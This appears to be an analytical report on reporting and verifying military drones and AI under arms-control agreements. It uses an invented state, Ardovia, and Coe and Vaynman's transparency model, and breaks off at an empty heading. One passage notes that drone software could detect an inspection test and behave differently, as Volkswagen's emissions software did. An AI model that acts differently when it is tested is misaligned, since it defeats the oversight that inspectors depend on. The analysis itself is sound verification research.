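Shops sell commercial quadcopters as flying cameras, and one becomes a weapon when a soldier fits it with a mechanism to release a grenade. A count of every quadcopter would include those used by film crews and fire brigades, while a count of only those carrying grenades would change daily. The UN Register of Conventional Arms has categories for armed uncrewed aircraft, but a label isn't enough to determine when a camera drone becomes one.

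A practical report would leave out drones that fly less than, say, 50 kilometres, and would list yearly purchases and the number of units trained to use them. This limit would have excluded all 117 drones in Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers, but lowering it wouldn't have helped Russia much, since no state declares the drones it plans to use in a secret operation.

A **loitering munition** circles an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, for example, looks for radar signals and flies into their source. According to CNAS's 2024 study, the Harpy and an American anti-ship missile that can also pick out its target probably already meet some governments' definitions of an autonomous weapon. Another Israeli model, the Rotem, can return to its operator if it finds nothing to attack, so the distinction between missiles and reusable drones doesn't help classify these weapons either.

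A better test is whether the weapon searches for its target after launch. States would then have to report the Harpy, whatever they call it. They would also have to report some torpedoes and mines that navies have used for decades, and a government that thinks of AI as new might object. But exempting them because of their age would let states avoid reporting new weapons by describing them as improved versions of old ones.

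If a drone's autonomy is off by default, its owner could describe it as remotely controlled, which it usually is, while a rival could call it autonomous because the autonomy can be switched on. The form should have one field for the normal setting and another for the most autonomous setting the installed software allows, along with the rank of the officer who may change the setting. If the form recorded only the normal setting, a state could hide the capability, and if it recorded only the most autonomous one, a neighbour could mistake the capability for routine practice.

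Software that has been written but not installed is harder to deal with. Including it on the form would require states to disclose research projects, but leaving it out would mean a government could keep the autonomous version on a server and send it to every drone on the first night of a war. The rule on updates would then require a report, but that is when the government would be least likely to file one.

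An army might use the same general-purpose commercial language model to summarise news in one office and to rank targets in another. The model is not a weapon, and the company that made it may not have had either use in mind, so the form should require an entry for the targeting but not for the news summaries. The entry would name the supplier and version, describe any further training or removal of safeguards, and identify who checks the output.

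The company may know some of this better than the army does, particularly if it updates the model remotely. GC REAIM wants developers of general-purpose AI to create ways of tracking military uses that governments could draw on. A ministry could also require the company, by contract, to report important changes. Neither approach would work well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer has no reliable way to know who uses it.

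### A specimen return

Ardovia is an invented coastal state without nuclear weapons. It faces a larger rival across a strait and has one main attack drone, the K-2. Its report has three tiers, because there is little overlap between the facts that are safe to publish, those a rival needs for planning and those that prevent an accident. Ardovia publishes the public tier once a year, giving ranges instead of exact totals.

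| Public, every year | Ardovia's entry |
|---|---|
| One-way attack drones that fly over 50 km | 4,000–5,000 |
| Surveillance drones that fly over 50 km | 600–800 |
| Small armed drones | 20,000 bought this year; 30 trained units |
| Spending on drones and military AI | $900 million |
| Transfers | 120 surveillance drones sold to one ally |
| Human approval | An officer approves every attack, except automatic defence against incoming drones and missiles |
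| Nuclear role | None; Ardovia has no nuclear weapons |
| Testing | Simulation, firing range and field trial, repeated after any update that changes how a weapon selects targets |

Ardovia must send the confidential tier to the other governments in the agreement every six months. It must also send a correction within 14 days of an update that lets a weapon do more without human involvement.

| Shared between governments, every six months | Ardovia's entry |
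|---|---|
| K-2 drones held | 4,200 |
| Range | 900 km with a 40 kg warhead; 1,300 km with none |
| Production | 1,800 built in six months; capacity of 400 a month if foreign engines arrive |
| Basing | 2,600 in the northern region, 1,600 in the southern |
| Autonomy | Navigates alone; can search for and choose targets in a mode that is off by default; a brigade commander may switch it on |
| Decision support | A modified commercial model ranks targets from satellite images and intercepted radio traffic; an officer reviews each one |
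| Computing | One military data centre; additional capacity from two companies |
| Test results | Withheld |

Notices before an event are shorter and more exact. Ardovia sends this one to its rival two weeks before an exercise.

| Notified before an event | Ardovia's entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Flight of 250 unarmed K-2 drones |
| Time and place | 3–6 May, northern coast, at least 30 km from the middle of the strait |
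| Autonomy | Search mode on from 4 May; all drones broadcast their position |
| Loss of control | Emergency signal on an agreed frequency, followed by a call within ten minutes |
| Contact | Duty officer on the direct line between the two headquarters |

From this, the rival's planners could work out that Ardovia's stock would last about 47 nights if it launched 100 K-2s a night and kept building ten a day. Planners who had expected the attacks to stop after two weeks would have to reconsider how many interceptors they needed, or whether a war was worth it. They would also learn that Ardovia depends on foreign engines, which it might have preferred to keep secret.

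When 250 drones took off on 3 May, the rival's radar operators would know why. If a drone crossed the strait, they would have a phone number to call and a reason to wait ten minutes before anyone fired. They would still not know how many of the 4,200 K-2s could get past their jammers in a war, because Ardovia withheld its test results and had tested the drone only in summer, over its own coast.

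## Whether the reports could be checked

If Ardovia joined a registry like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as the brief proposes, inspectors would have to check whether it holds 4,200 K-2 drones and whether an officer reviews each target its software suggests. The agency's methods would help somewhat with counting the drones but hardly at all with confirming the officer's reviews.

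### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons tells the agency how much nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how its plants are laid out. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and inspectors compare the books with what they measure. The gap between the two is "material unaccounted for":

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{measured closing stock})$$

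Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 511, nine kilograms are unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight as roughly enough for one bomb. But a 2% error in the final measurement would explain the gap. Inspectors therefore need precise instruments, as well as seals and cameras that show whether anyone moved material between visits.

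Inspectors cannot find an undeclared plant by checking a country's nuclear accounts. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and after this came to light in 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts this agreement reports much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material, usually at a day's notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there and test the cloth for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away.

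In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. In 137 of those states it had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which together give it the widest legal access. According to a table by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137, slightly more than half. In another 61, it could conclude only that declared material was in peaceful use, because it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material.

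Inspectors also need access. The IAEA (2025) stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks of June 2025 began. That November, its director general told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but that the status of Iran's enriched uranium still needed urgent attention. A drone registry would probably also lose its inspectors when fighting began, which is when its members would most want new figures.

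### What could take the place of uranium

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent to the physical measurements used to verify nuclear agreements. Nuclear safeguards work because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and give off measurable radiation. The paper gives an example from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Specialists from hostile countries could all check such a measurement against the same standard.

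Inspectors could check reports on long-range attack drones by counting engines, since each drone needs one, though small piston engines also have civilian uses. Jet engines would be a better marker because fewer firms make them. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles. If that means more of them use jet engines, the newest types could be easier to trace than the old ones.

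Small drones have no distinctive part that inspectors could monitor at a factory. UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023) describes the line between the best civilian models and the simplest military ones as increasingly blurred. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) describes how armed groups in Myanmar build and modify drones with commercial components, public instructions and improvised production. An army could do the same with a workshop in every brigade, and inspectors at factories would not see those drones.

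For AI, the candidate is the advanced chip, which only a few factories can make, though a drone can do without one.

Drone inspectors could tolerate larger errors than nuclear inspectors. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman's 2021 study of technology and arms control, points out that states need more transparency when a hidden violation would change the military balance more. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb, while a neighbour whose defences can engage 150 drones a night would be threatened by 4,000 missing drones but hardly by 80. A drone count could therefore be wrong by a tenth and still be useful.

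### Checking the number and range of drones

A state can do some of the checking alone, mostly with satellites. According to Vaynman, the company Planet Labs was selling images in 2020 in which each pixel covered 50 centimetres, and some firms planned to reach 10 centimetres within a decade. At 50 centimetres, a drone the size of a Shahed, about 3.5 metres long and 2.5 across, fills roughly seven pixels by five. An analyst could see an object on the launcher but might not be able to tell whether it was a drone or a decoy. A small quadcopter would be smaller than one pixel.

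Ordinary satellite photographs also don't show what is under a roof. A thousand Shahed-sized drones laid flat would cover about 8,750 square metres, a little more than a football pitch. They would fit in an ordinary warehouse on racks three high.

Factories are easier to watch because they change slowly. Analysts can measure floor space, count deliveries and see a new hall going up. They could probably tell from this whether Ardovia builds 400 drones a month or 4,000, but not whether it builds 400 or 500. A state could also spread production among small workshops. Vaynman expects 3D printing to make violations easier to hide for this reason, although networked printers might let a rival's hackers find out what the printers were making.

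Customs records could narrow the estimate. If Ardovia's foreign supplier shipped 2,400 engines in the six months in which Ardovia says it built 1,800 drones, Ardovia would have to explain the other 600, which might be spares. This check works only if the supplier's government shares its records, and smuggled engines would not appear in them.

With figures for production and losses, analysts could account for drones somewhat as they do for plutonium, adding what a state builds to its opening stock and subtracting what it sells, crashes or fires. That would work tolerably in peacetime, but in a war the errors add up. If Russia kept up its May 2026 rate of 2,500 drones a week for a year, a 5% underestimate of its output would miss 6,500 drones, more than Ardovia's whole force.

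Exercises and combat reveal the minimum number of drones a country has and the minimum range of each type. If 250 K-2s take off, Ardovia has at least 250, and if one flies 900 kilometres, the type can fly at least that far. To estimate the maximum range, somebody has to examine the drone. Suppose the K-2 cruises at 180 kilometres an hour and burns ten litres of fuel an hour. With a 50-litre tank, it can fly for five hours and cover 900 kilometres. Another 22 litres, about what a jerrycan holds, would extend its range to nearly 1,300 kilometres. A mechanic could add that capacity within hours of an inspector confirming the declared range.

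Wreckage lets investigators measure the tank without the owner's consent, and serial numbers can reveal how many drones a factory has made. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate output at 246 a month, when ordinary intelligence put it at about 1,400. German records later showed 245. If the numbers run in order from 1, and the highest among *k* wrecks is *m*, the estimated total is:

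$$N \approx m + \frac{m}{k} - 1$$

If 20 K-2 wrecks were recovered and their highest serial number was 4,000, the estimate would be about 4,199 drones built. That total would include the drones Ardovia had already used, and a factory that knew about this method could scramble its serial numbers. Wreckage also comes too late to help the first country attacked, though countries outside the war can learn from it before they face the same drone.

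With Ardovia's cooperation, inspectors could do much better. They could attach a numbered, hard-to-copy tag to every declared long-range drone, similar to the identifying numbers that missiles carried under the New START treaty. A single untagged K-2 would then prove the return false, so inspectors would not need to count every drone, but they would still have to find an untagged one. Suppose Ardovia hides untagged drones in five of its 500 military buildings and inspectors may open 20. If they choose at random, they have about an 18% chance of opening at least one of the five. If satellites and informers have narrowed the search to 50 buildings that include all five, the chance rises to 93%.

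Tags, engine records and visits of this kind could together probably confirm a declared total of long-range drones to within 10 or 20%, but they would also give the rival a good idea of where to strike. Without cooperation, the rival might be able to tell 4,000 drones from 20,000, but not from 6,000. Nobody could confirm the number of small armed drones, even with cooperation.

### Why inspectors can't see autonomy

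Inspectors who found exactly 4,200 tagged K-2s would still not know what the drones could do on their own. Examining the hardware can sometimes rule out autonomy, because a drone can't choose its own targets without a camera or other sensor to find them and a processor able to interpret the sensor's data. But if a drone has both, an inspection can't show that it attacks only when a person tells it to.

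Ardovia could let inspectors check which software was installed without showing them the code. A computer can reduce any program to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single line. Ardovia would file the hash with its return, and inspectors would compare it with hashes computed from drones they picked at random. A match would show that those drones carried the declared version. But inspectors would still have to trust Ardovia's description of what that version does, and technicians could install a different one after the inspection.

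Inspectors might also cut the radio link during a trial to see whether the drone continued its attack. If it did, it would be autonomous, but turning back would not prove that it wasn't, because its software might have detected the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them.

The remaining option is to examine the model itself. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to break a neural network down into parts people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that it is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. Governments preparing for a possible war with each other would presumably be harder to convince.

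### Other ways to check military AI

Watching how a system behaves is the only method here that armed forces already use every day. If Ardovia says its drones stay at least 30 kilometres from the middle of the strait, its rival can test that with radar. After 100 flights without a breach, the rival could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such flights would break the rule. This estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and a war would change them.

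Logs of human approval could help show whether an officer reviews each target. Whenever the software proposed a strike, a sealed recorder would store what the officer saw, how long the decision took and what the officer decided. The recorder could also send a hash of each entry to a neutral body, so that the army could not rewrite the log later without being detected. The hash would reveal nothing about the strike. After an incident, investigators would ask for the entry and check it against the hash. They could also look for missing entries. If the victim had counted 100 strikes and the log held only 80, some might be missing. The log would not show whether the officer had thought about a decision, but approvals every four seconds would suggest that the officer was not reading the proposals.

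Engineers could build such a recorder with existing technology, and airliners have carried something similar for decades. But no agreement lets a rival's investigators see military logs, and armies would be reluctant to sign one.

Chip accounting would follow the most powerful AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, with observers at the production sites. Laboratories would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, the chance that at least one would end up in the sample is:

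$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If 100 devices are doctored, the chance of detection is below 10%, so this check is better at catching large-scale cheating. Chip makers already test their products and governments already license some exports, but no international body keeps such a registry.

The hardware that Aarne and Petrie have in mind would also provide evidence of how it was used. A second processor, housed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, would record what the chip did. It could then produce a signed statement, for instance that the chip had not been used in any training run above a certain size. A rival could verify the signature and learn that one fact without seeing the data or the model.

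The rival would also have to trust the second processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock itself if the processors' outputs disagreed. Companies already sell security modules with some of the necessary functions, but Aarne and Petrie expect most commercial designs to be too weak for use between rival states. They consider the protective case the hardest part, because engineers can't prove that a physical barrier is secure the way they can sometimes prove that software is correct. Their work is still a proposal, some way from a device that two hostile governments would both accept.

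Neither chip accounting nor attestation would reveal much about a small model aboard a drone. The largest training runs use many thousands of advanced chips in buildings that satellites can see, but engineers can train a model to recognise vehicles on a few graphics cards and copy it to every drone they have. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape their system, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful models, which they consider the greatest risk to international security. That is a reasonable defence of their plan, but the plan would do little for Ardovia's rival, which faces 4,200 cheap drones with small models in them.

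### Drones under ceasefires

Ceasefires come closest to a practical test of drone monitoring, because monitors must decide whether someone has broken a rule while both sides still have reason to lie. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) in January, explains in detail how monitors might use technology in Ukraine. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by UNIDIR in November, covers the problems drones cause for ceasefires and offers options to mediators, negotiators and monitors.

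Monitors would probably have to watch a front of more than 1,000 kilometres with a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. Kemp proposes keeping both armies' drones out of the zone, or at least banning them from flying below an agreed altitude such as 3,000 metres. Radio receivers along the edge would detect the signals that control drones and carry their video. The monitors' own drones would use reserved channels, and every authorised drone would broadcast a constantly changing digital signature that both sides could look up in a shared record. A drone without a valid signature would set off an alarm, and radar and zoom cameras would then track it.

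Some drones would still get through. Soldiers can steer a drone by fibre-optic cable, which makes it immune to jamming and leaves no radio control signal for the receivers to detect. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone would cross the zone in nine minutes. Even a monitor who saw it coming might not know who had sent it. Kemp expects that rogue fighters could launch one-off attacks and that either side could stage an attack to blame the other.

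Combatants would also target the monitors' equipment. In eastern Ukraine, they shot at the cameras and drones of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's monitoring mission before Russia's 2022 invasion. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine*, the mission's report for 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion, recorded hundreds of ceasefire violations and interference with a monitoring drone's satellite navigation. The monitors could see that the ceasefire was failing, but they had no means of stopping the invasion.

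Two enemies' reports may establish very little about what happened without an agreed way to investigate. In *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire*, Pruchnicka and Papachristou (2026) write that both sides reported fighting during the truce of 9 to 11 May. A victim may also hide an attack. In August, Yehoshua (2026) reported in *Hezbollah violated ceasefire with FPV drone strike on IDF force, military confirms* that the Israeli army, on its northern commander's orders, had at first concealed a Hezbollah drone attack in southern Lebanon. Nobody was hurt, and a commander might stay silent to avoid public pressure to retaliate. A system that relied only on victims' reports would have missed this attack at first.

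Monitoring can also cause trouble. Drawing lessons from Korea's demilitarised zone, the GCSP (2026) warns that monitors who use drones and AI carelessly could contribute to unintended conflict. Kemp adds that combatants sometimes attack monitoring equipment to test how its owners will react, and that the parties may see monitoring as spying.

A ban on drones in a buffer zone is much easier to check than a national total, because a single drone over the zone breaks the rule, no matter how many its owner has. Kemp also suggests putting withdrawn weapons behind a perimeter that detects any movement in or out. Ardovia could store most of its K-2s that way in peacetime. Its rival might never be sure of the total, but would have some warning if 2,000 drones left the depot in one night.

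### What states could check in 2026

These ratings cover the main entries on the form. "Own means" includes satellites, radar, spies and wreckage. Checking an entry rated "with cooperation" requires inspectors, shared records or demonstrations that the reporting state allows.

| Entry | Rating | What a check could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Type of drone | Own means | Its shape and main role, once it has flown or crashed |
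| Number of long-range drones | With cooperation | The total to within perhaps 10 or 20% |
| Number of small armed drones | Not at present | Little beyond large purchases |
| Range | With cooperation | A good estimate, until a mechanic changes the tank |
| Payload | With cooperation | The weight a drone can carry, though crews can swap warheads |
| Degree of autonomy | Not at present | Sometimes that a drone lacks the hardware for it |
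| Production capacity | Own means | A rough figure for large factories; engine records would improve it |
| Basing | Own means | Large depots and busy launch sites, but not hidden stores |
| Transfers | With cooperation | Sales that the seller or buyer has recorded |
| What an AI system is for | Not at present | That it can do the declared job, but not that it does nothing else |
| Its place between detection and attack | Not at present | A demonstration of the declared steps |
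| Human approval of attacks | Not at present | Possibly more, if armies ever share their logs |
| AI in nuclear command | Not at present | Almost nothing without access that no nuclear power is likely to give |
| Testing procedures | With cooperation | That a test took place and what observers saw |
| Computing resources | Own means | The location and rough size of large data centres, but not the military share |

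The entries that other states can check are mostly about physical objects, while those they cannot check are mostly about software and the people who use it. Inspectors could use some of the IAEA's methods to check a registry limited to long-range drones, their factories and large data centres. They could not use those methods for the register of highly autonomous systems also called for in the brief, because they have no reliable way to tell which systems belong on it.

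### What an unchecked declaration is worth

In Fearon's model, a claim that costs nothing to fake gives a rival no information. Most of Ardovia's return would cost something to fake, because each false entry increases the risk of getting caught. Suppose its rival thinks it equally likely that Ardovia has 4,200 drones or 9,000. An Ardovia with 4,200 would report 4,200, and an Ardovia with 9,000 would report 4,200 with probability *λ*. After reading a return of 4,200, the rival should put the chance that Ardovia has 9,000 at:

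$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Ardovia, a hypothetical state, has a certain drone capability, a report denying it may lower that estimate. If Ardovia would certainly lie to hide the capability, the rival learns nothing from the report and the estimate stays at 50%. If fear of exposure cuts the chance of a lie to one in four, the estimate falls to 20%. This can happen without inspections, as long as Ardovia thinks a satellite or a defector might expose the lie.

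A state that files false reports also has to keep them consistent. To hide 4,800 drones, Ardovia would have to understate its production or overstate its losses, and perhaps account for extra engines and storage. According to Vaynman, when satellites were scarce, information that rivals volunteered under arms agreements made intelligence agencies' work easier. Looking for evidence against a declared figure is easier than estimating the whole force from nothing. A government may then be able to use commercial satellite images to prove publicly that a report is false without revealing its secret sources.

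Some declarations can be checked soon after they are made, without an inspector. On 3 May, Ardovia's rival will know whether the drones in the exercise notice appeared where Ardovia had announced, but not whether they were unarmed. A record of accurate notices would give the rival reason to trust later ones, although an attacker could exploit that trust by disguising a raid as an exercise.

An unchecked statement about autonomy is much less useful, because Ardovia could expect to get away with a lie. Its rival would be unwise to plan its defences around a promise that the K-2's search mode is off. The statement might still be useful after an accident. If a K-2 attacked a ship on its own after Ardovia had reported that the drone could not choose targets, investigators could point to that report and require Ardovia's officers to explain the discrepancy.

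## When disclosure makes a state less secure

A report can prevent a war and still leave the state that filed it worse off. In the earlier dispute over a province, state B avoided a war by reporting its jammers. That helps B only if state A cannot counter them. Suppose the report also gives the frequencies the jammers cover, and A retunes its drones to avoid them. A's true chance of winning then rises from 50% to 75%. Before the report, B would have conceded no more than 60 of the province's 100. Now A will accept no less than 65. The two governments can still settle peacefully because they agree about the odds, but B loses more territory because it disclosed the frequencies.

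Disclosing the jammers' frequencies improved A's chances, whereas disclosing only that the jammers existed would have corrected its estimate. Whether disclosure adds more security than it takes away depends on how far states can correct a rival's estimates without also improving its chances. Political scientists call this the transparency–security trade-off. Information that shows a state is keeping an agreement may also help a rival fight that state.

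### A model of the trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two states, A and B. B may try to build a new weapon, and A monitors it. In each period they divide something worth 1, such as a year's income from a province. A either offers a division or takes a costly action against B, such as invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to fund an attempt to build the weapon. A learns at once if an attempt succeeds but may miss one that fails. Under a deal, B agrees not to build the weapon, and A gives it a larger share in return until A catches it cheating.

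A can rely on its own satellites and spies, without any help from B, when:

$$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge -k + \delta\lambda[W - V]$$

- *δ* is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.
- *λ* is the chance that one period's attempt produces the weapon.
- *τ* is the chance that A detects an attempt that failed.
- *k* is what an attempt costs B.
- *W* is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the weapon.
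- *V* is what B can expect if A catches and punishes it.
- *S* is what the two states gain together by keeping the deal instead of falling back on the punishment. It is also the most that A can offer B as a reward.

The left side is the reward B would lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B loses the reward if it builds the weapon, because A then sees it, or if it tries and fails but A detects the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying to build it.

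If *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 0.05, *S* = 1 and *W* − *V* = 3, the right side is 0.22 and the left side is 0.09 + 0.81*τ*, so *τ* must be at least about 16%. A can therefore miss five out of six failed attempts and still deter B. If B kept trying anyway, it would have about a 41% chance of getting the weapon before A caught it, but that chance would not be worth the reward B would give up.

Weapons that a state can build quickly require closer watching. A has to detect 43% of failed attempts if *λ* doubles to 0.2 and nothing else changes, and 49% if *λ* stays at 0.1 but the weapon is worth twice as much to B.

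In practice *S* and *V* would also change, because they are equilibrium values that depend on what both states would do if the deal collapsed. An *S* of 1 fits a case in which the alternative to a deal is a war that destroys 1. If A would rather tolerate B's arming than fight, a deal saves only the expected cost of the arming, about 0.26 with these numbers. A then has much less to take away from a state that cheats, and to deter cheating it must detect 92% of failed attempts.

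If satellites and spies can't raise *τ* to the required level, B can raise it by admitting inspectors or sending reports. But what A learns may also make an attack on B more profitable. With *δ* at 0.9, everything the two states will ever divide is worth 10 today. Suppose B would accept no less than 3, because it could get that much by expelling the inspectors and arming. That leaves at most 7 for A. A will keep the deal if attacking B is worth 6 to it. But if the inspectors' findings raise that value to 7.5, A would rather attack, and no division keeps both states in the deal.

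Openness by B therefore reduces B's temptation to cheat but increases A's temptation to attack. A deal is impossible if even the least openness needed to deter B from cheating would lead A to attack. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness did not make attack more tempting, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon, because B could let A see everything without becoming less secure.

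Coe and Vaynman's model also suggests that refusing inspections is poor evidence of a secret weapons programme. When there is no deal, both states know that B is arming, so B has no secret programme to protect. B still keeps inspectors out, they explain in an appendix, because letting them in would only help A to fight or to bargain harder. The appendix also shows that when both states can arm, a severe trade-off between transparency and security for either one is enough to prevent a deal that opens both to monitoring.

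### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could not get that proof alone, and only inspectors who could go anywhere might have provided it. Iraq hid nuclear work, and it also concealed most of its biological programme for years after the war, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

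The United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places like these. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

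Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and there would have been no war. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support the claim about inspections, since his officials discuss the danger that inspectors posed to the regime. The claim about war is harder to accept, because a government already working to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied with disarming him.

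Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Armies were also difficult, since a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Allied inspectors had checked limits on both in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused to accept such inspections at home.

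The British refusal is the closest of these cases to a dispute over reporting, because Britain mostly wanted to hide how little it had. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also worried that French inspectors who saw the empty stores might stop believing Britain's promise, made in the Locarno treaty, to help defend France against Germany. Reporting an accurate figure for ammunition would have done the same damage, even without inspectors.

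The superpowers occasionally overcame this problem during the Cold War. They failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972, again without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that missiles had also become easier to distinguish from civilian space rockets, because both sides had begun to put them in silos instead of on open launch pads.

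The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its factories on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much less access to missile production. At the one plant they could monitor, a sensor identified banned missiles without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which might embarrass the country if exposed but would not help an enemy win a war. Some of the information that armed forces refuse to report about drones may also be embarrassing without being useful to an enemy.

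### Reports without limits

Only part of this theory applies to the reporting proposal, because the proposal sets no limits. States would not save the cost of an arms race, and the main benefit would be fewer mistakes. But reporting could still help a rival. Coe and Vaynman note that even voluntary reports can create this danger, because a rival may infer more from a report than the reporting state intended.

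Suppose that mutual reports would cut the chance of a hypothetical state, Ardovia, and its rival going to war by mistake from 2% a year to 1.5%. If such a war would do Ardovia 100 units of harm, the reports prevent an expected 0.5 units a year. Suppose also that what the rival learns from the reports would add 10 units of harm in any war. If there is a 1% chance each year that the rival attacks deliberately, the total chance of war with reporting is 2.5% and the expected harm from disclosure is 0.25 units, so reporting is worthwhile. If the chance of a deliberate attack is 5%, the expected harm is 0.65 units and Ardovia should not report. Reporting therefore makes more sense for rivals who mainly fear an accidental war than for those who expect an invasion.

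A state would cheat by filing a false return. The gain from a reporting agreement is probably small compared with the gain from avoiding an arms race, so a state caught lying would have little to lose. That makes lies harder to deter, as in the example where A had to detect 92% of failed attempts. But B would also be less tempted to lie, because it would be hiding drones it was free to build anyway and would gain only the advantage of surprise.

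Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring never reveals anything that helps the observed state, because that state would already have published it. If so, compulsory reports would add only the facts that states want to hide, which is a reason not to require them. The assumption is too strong, since a state may have strengths that its rivals refuse to believe in, as Japan did in 1904, and a verified report could prove them. States may also be willing to exchange facts they would rather hide. Ardovia loses something by revealing its stock of drones, but it may gain more from learning about its rival's.

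### Drones, targeting software and computing clusters

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies by two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when military use is hard to distinguish, and each visit exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

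Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology is not widely integrated, so an inspector in an enrichment plant sees little of a country's other defences. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but raised no concern about the rest of the country's security. Vaynman and Volpe think this isolation helps explain why states accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Drones and AI are not isolated in this way, which is a reason to doubt the brief's plan to copy that agency.

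Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies and found five that were both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone". The five are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. States have reached almost no agreements to limit these technologies. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no international verification system. Five is a small number, and the researchers had to judge both properties themselves, but the pattern fits the theory.

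Some drones are easier to distinguish than others, though, so the table gives approximate ratings on the two properties for narrower groups.

| Technology | Can outsiders recognise military use? | How widely integrated is it? | What a state could report most safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopters | Rarely, until somebody arms one | Very widely, in armies and shops | Yearly purchases |
| Long-range attack drones | Usually, from the warhead and launcher | Widely in some armies, with few civilian uses | A national total |
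| Targeting software | Hardly ever | Widely, and increasingly | The rules for using it |
| Large computing clusters | They can see the building but not the work inside | Very widely | Rough size |

The problem is worst for targeting software. Vaynman and Volpe expect that any sign of military use will be hidden in the code, and that states will refuse to show the code because it could reveal how their other systems work. They suggest agreements about behaviour instead, the approach CNAS also took to autonomous craft.

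According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), satellites can find large computing clusters, but a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector checking one kind of work could learn about the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that an enemy could use the clusters' addresses as a target list, but that the addresses could also help states enforce an agreement.

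### When states reveal their secrets

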